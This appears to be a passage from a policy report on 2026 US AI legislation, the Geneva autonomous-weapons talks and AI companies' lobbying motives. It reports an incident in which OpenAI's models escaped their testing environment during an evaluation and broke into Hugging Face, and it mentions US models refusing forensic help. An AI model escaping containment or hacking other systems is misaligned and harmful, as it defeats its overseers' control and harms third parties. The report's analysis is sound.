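Officials were supposed to finish the voluntary framework by about 1 August but had not published it by 9 September. That day Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, and 27 other organisations wrote to Trump asking him to release it. The signatories included Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants stricter regulation, and Americans for Prosperity, which generally wants less regulation.

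In its letter, ARI (2026) accepts that some details may have to stay secret. Its best argument is that if only the largest companies know what the government looks for, they can design their models and release dates around it, while small laboratories have to guess. ARI also points out that members of Congress could not read the framework while they were trying to write a law on the same subject.

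A classified test can be justified, because publishing it would help a company train its model to pass and might show attackers what to look for. It is much harder to justify hiding from the public who makes the decision, how long it takes and how a company can appeal.

### The break-in and the Senate

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face that later alarmed Amodei. According to the senators' letter, OpenAI's models had escaped their testing environment during an internal evaluation. OpenAI called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident" (quoted in Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

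The senators added that Hugging Face, the victim, had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American models, which had safeguards against helping hackers, kept refusing to help with the forensic work.

Warner introduced the Secure AI Development Act, a bill for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models, on the day that OpenAI made the break-in public. His staff must have written the bill earlier, so the break-in can at most have helped him promote it.

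More bills were in circulation by September. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes several, with quite different ideas of what the law should do:

- Obernolte and Trahan's bill would make large developers publish safety frameworks, and override state laws on AI development for three years.
- Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models for dangers including loss of control.
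- Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran wanted powerful models to have a "kill switch", and the Department of Homeland Security to have the power to order a shutdown.

Other senators were discussing a general duty. Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that they might let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, which is close to the duty of reasonable care that Newsom had vetoed.

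Party leaders were much less eager. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, thought companies could "self-police" and that the industry's fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated. Trump called the issue a "hoax". John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, saw no proposal that was ready for a vote. Several Republican senators told Roll Call that they had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at their policy lunch on 15 September, three days after Amodei's call to slow down.

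The next day John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by *unanimous consent*, a procedure that lets a bill through without a recorded vote if no senator objects. The bill would have required companies to build an emergency shutdown for superintelligent models. Touchberry (2026) reported in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul* that Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. According to Anadolu Agency's Turkish-language report, *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*, his reason was that Congress could kill innovation by rushing to act before it understood the technology. Ducey had said nearly the same thing to Musk nine years earlier.

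Two weeks later, Warner had a similar experience when an objection stopped his AI safety bill, while the Senate passed two of his other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

The failed requests for unanimous consent did not show whether either bill had the support of 51 senators, or the 60 usually needed to end debate, because one senator can block such a request. The lack of an ordinary vote is stronger evidence that support was weak. On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not even manage to introduce a joint bill before the November election. Warner promised to keep trying, but neither bill had become law by early December.

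### Did a visible incident bring binding law?

By 5 December, 137 days after OpenAI's disclosure, Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI safety. Many people on both sides of the AI debate have assumed that it would act once something went visibly wrong.

That is too short a time to settle the matter. Congress responded faster to thalidomide, but it already had Kefauver's bill to work on, and it took longer to respond to the poisoned elixir of 1937. An election also took up much of the autumn of 2026.

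The incident was also a weak test of the claim. Disasters usually move legislators through their victims, and the break-in left no injured people for reporters to interview. A focusing event can also work by revealing a future harm, but only if people understand what it reveals. Those who already feared AI saw models acting against their developer's wishes, while others could see a security failure that the companies involved had dealt with.

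The incident helped produce promises. Trump signed the accord 15 days after he used the word "hoax," and the accord's passage about hacking was a response to disclosures like OpenAI's. Amodei and others who called for a slowdown that month may deserve some of the credit. The accord may also have reduced the pressure on Congress to act, since Johnson had wanted the companies to police themselves and they had now agreed to.

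Europe, California and New York had all passed binding laws on frontier AI before the break-in, so legislation doesn't require a visible incident. The break-in has not yet led to a US federal law. Who holds power seems to explain more of this difference than the evidence does, because federal and state legislators had read about the same dangers.

A deadly incident would probably be different. But Congress might then pass whichever bill was ready, as it did with thalidomide, and the bills of 2026 would do very different things. A kill switch would help with a model running on its developer's computers, but not with one whose weights people had already copied. The Obernolte–Trahan bill would mostly make companies describe their precautions. People who want a good law after a disaster therefore have a reason to argue about the details now, even if nothing can pass.

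### Thirteen years in Geneva

Autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a person approving each attack, are the AI danger that governments have discussed the longest. Campaigners launched a coalition against "killer robots" in April 2013. That November, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that had produced the ban on blinding lasers, agreed to start talks on these weapons.

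The warning got onto the agenda in seven months, but getting any further took 13 years. In August 2017, a month after Musk's speech in Providence, he and more than 100 other founders of AI and robotics companies urged the talks to hurry. In 2019 governments endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles. The Science Diplomat reported in November 2026 that governments had finally agreed to start developing international rules. Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding.

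The weapons came into existence during the delay, so the chance to act beforehand was lost. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones able to attack without a link to an operator, although it did not establish that the drones had killed anyone that way.

The need for consensus is only part of the explanation, because the laser talks needed it too and took much less time. Armies lost little from the ban on blinding lasers, whereas autonomy is very useful to them. A drone that can finish its attack alone still works when the enemy jams its radio. Autonomy is also harder to define, since navies have had guns that can automatically shoot down incoming missiles for decades, and few governments want to ban those.

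The talks suggest that a framework agreement does not automatically lead to specific rules. The convention already had a procedure for adding protocols, and campaigners had asked fairly explicitly for a human to control each decision to attack. But Russia resisted binding rules, and the United States had proposed spending five years on a non-binding agreement.

### Whose interests the alarm serves

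Many of the loudest warnings come from companies that sell AI, and there are reasons to doubt their motives. Calling a product dangerous implies that it is powerful, which may impress investors. Regulation can also burden small rivals more than large companies. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) argues, more cynically, that companies can propose sweeping policies they know will not be adopted, and later claim that they warned the government.

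The record partly supports this suspicion. Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023. A month later *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken the AI Act. In 2024 the company opposed SB 1047, arguing that Congress rather than a state should regulate frontier models.

But this behaviour doesn't fit the idea that companies raise the alarm to get regulated. If they had wanted strict rules to keep out competitors, they should have welcomed SB 1047, which exempted almost all small companies, and the 90-day review. Instead, much of the industry fought both. OpenAI has acted more like a company that is happy to discuss the danger in general but resists most requirements that would burden it.

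Companies also differ from one another. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that the benefits of the amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs, and endorsed SB 53 the following year. Taking these positions is slightly better evidence of sincerity than publishing an essay, although SB 53 mostly required things Anthropic already did.

Some of the people warning about AI have no AI product to sell. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, and Bengio is a university professor. PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026) reported that AI researchers had resigned over safety concerns. People who leave well-paid jobs over a danger probably believe it is real, though they may be wrong. Investors who call the danger exaggerated also make money if governments believe them.

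A legislator can learn more from a company's position on a particular bill than from its opinion on whether AI could cause human extinction. When a chief executive calls for regulation, the legislator can ask which pending bill the company supports, which clauses its lobbyists have tried to remove, and whether it would let the government publish the results of its tests.
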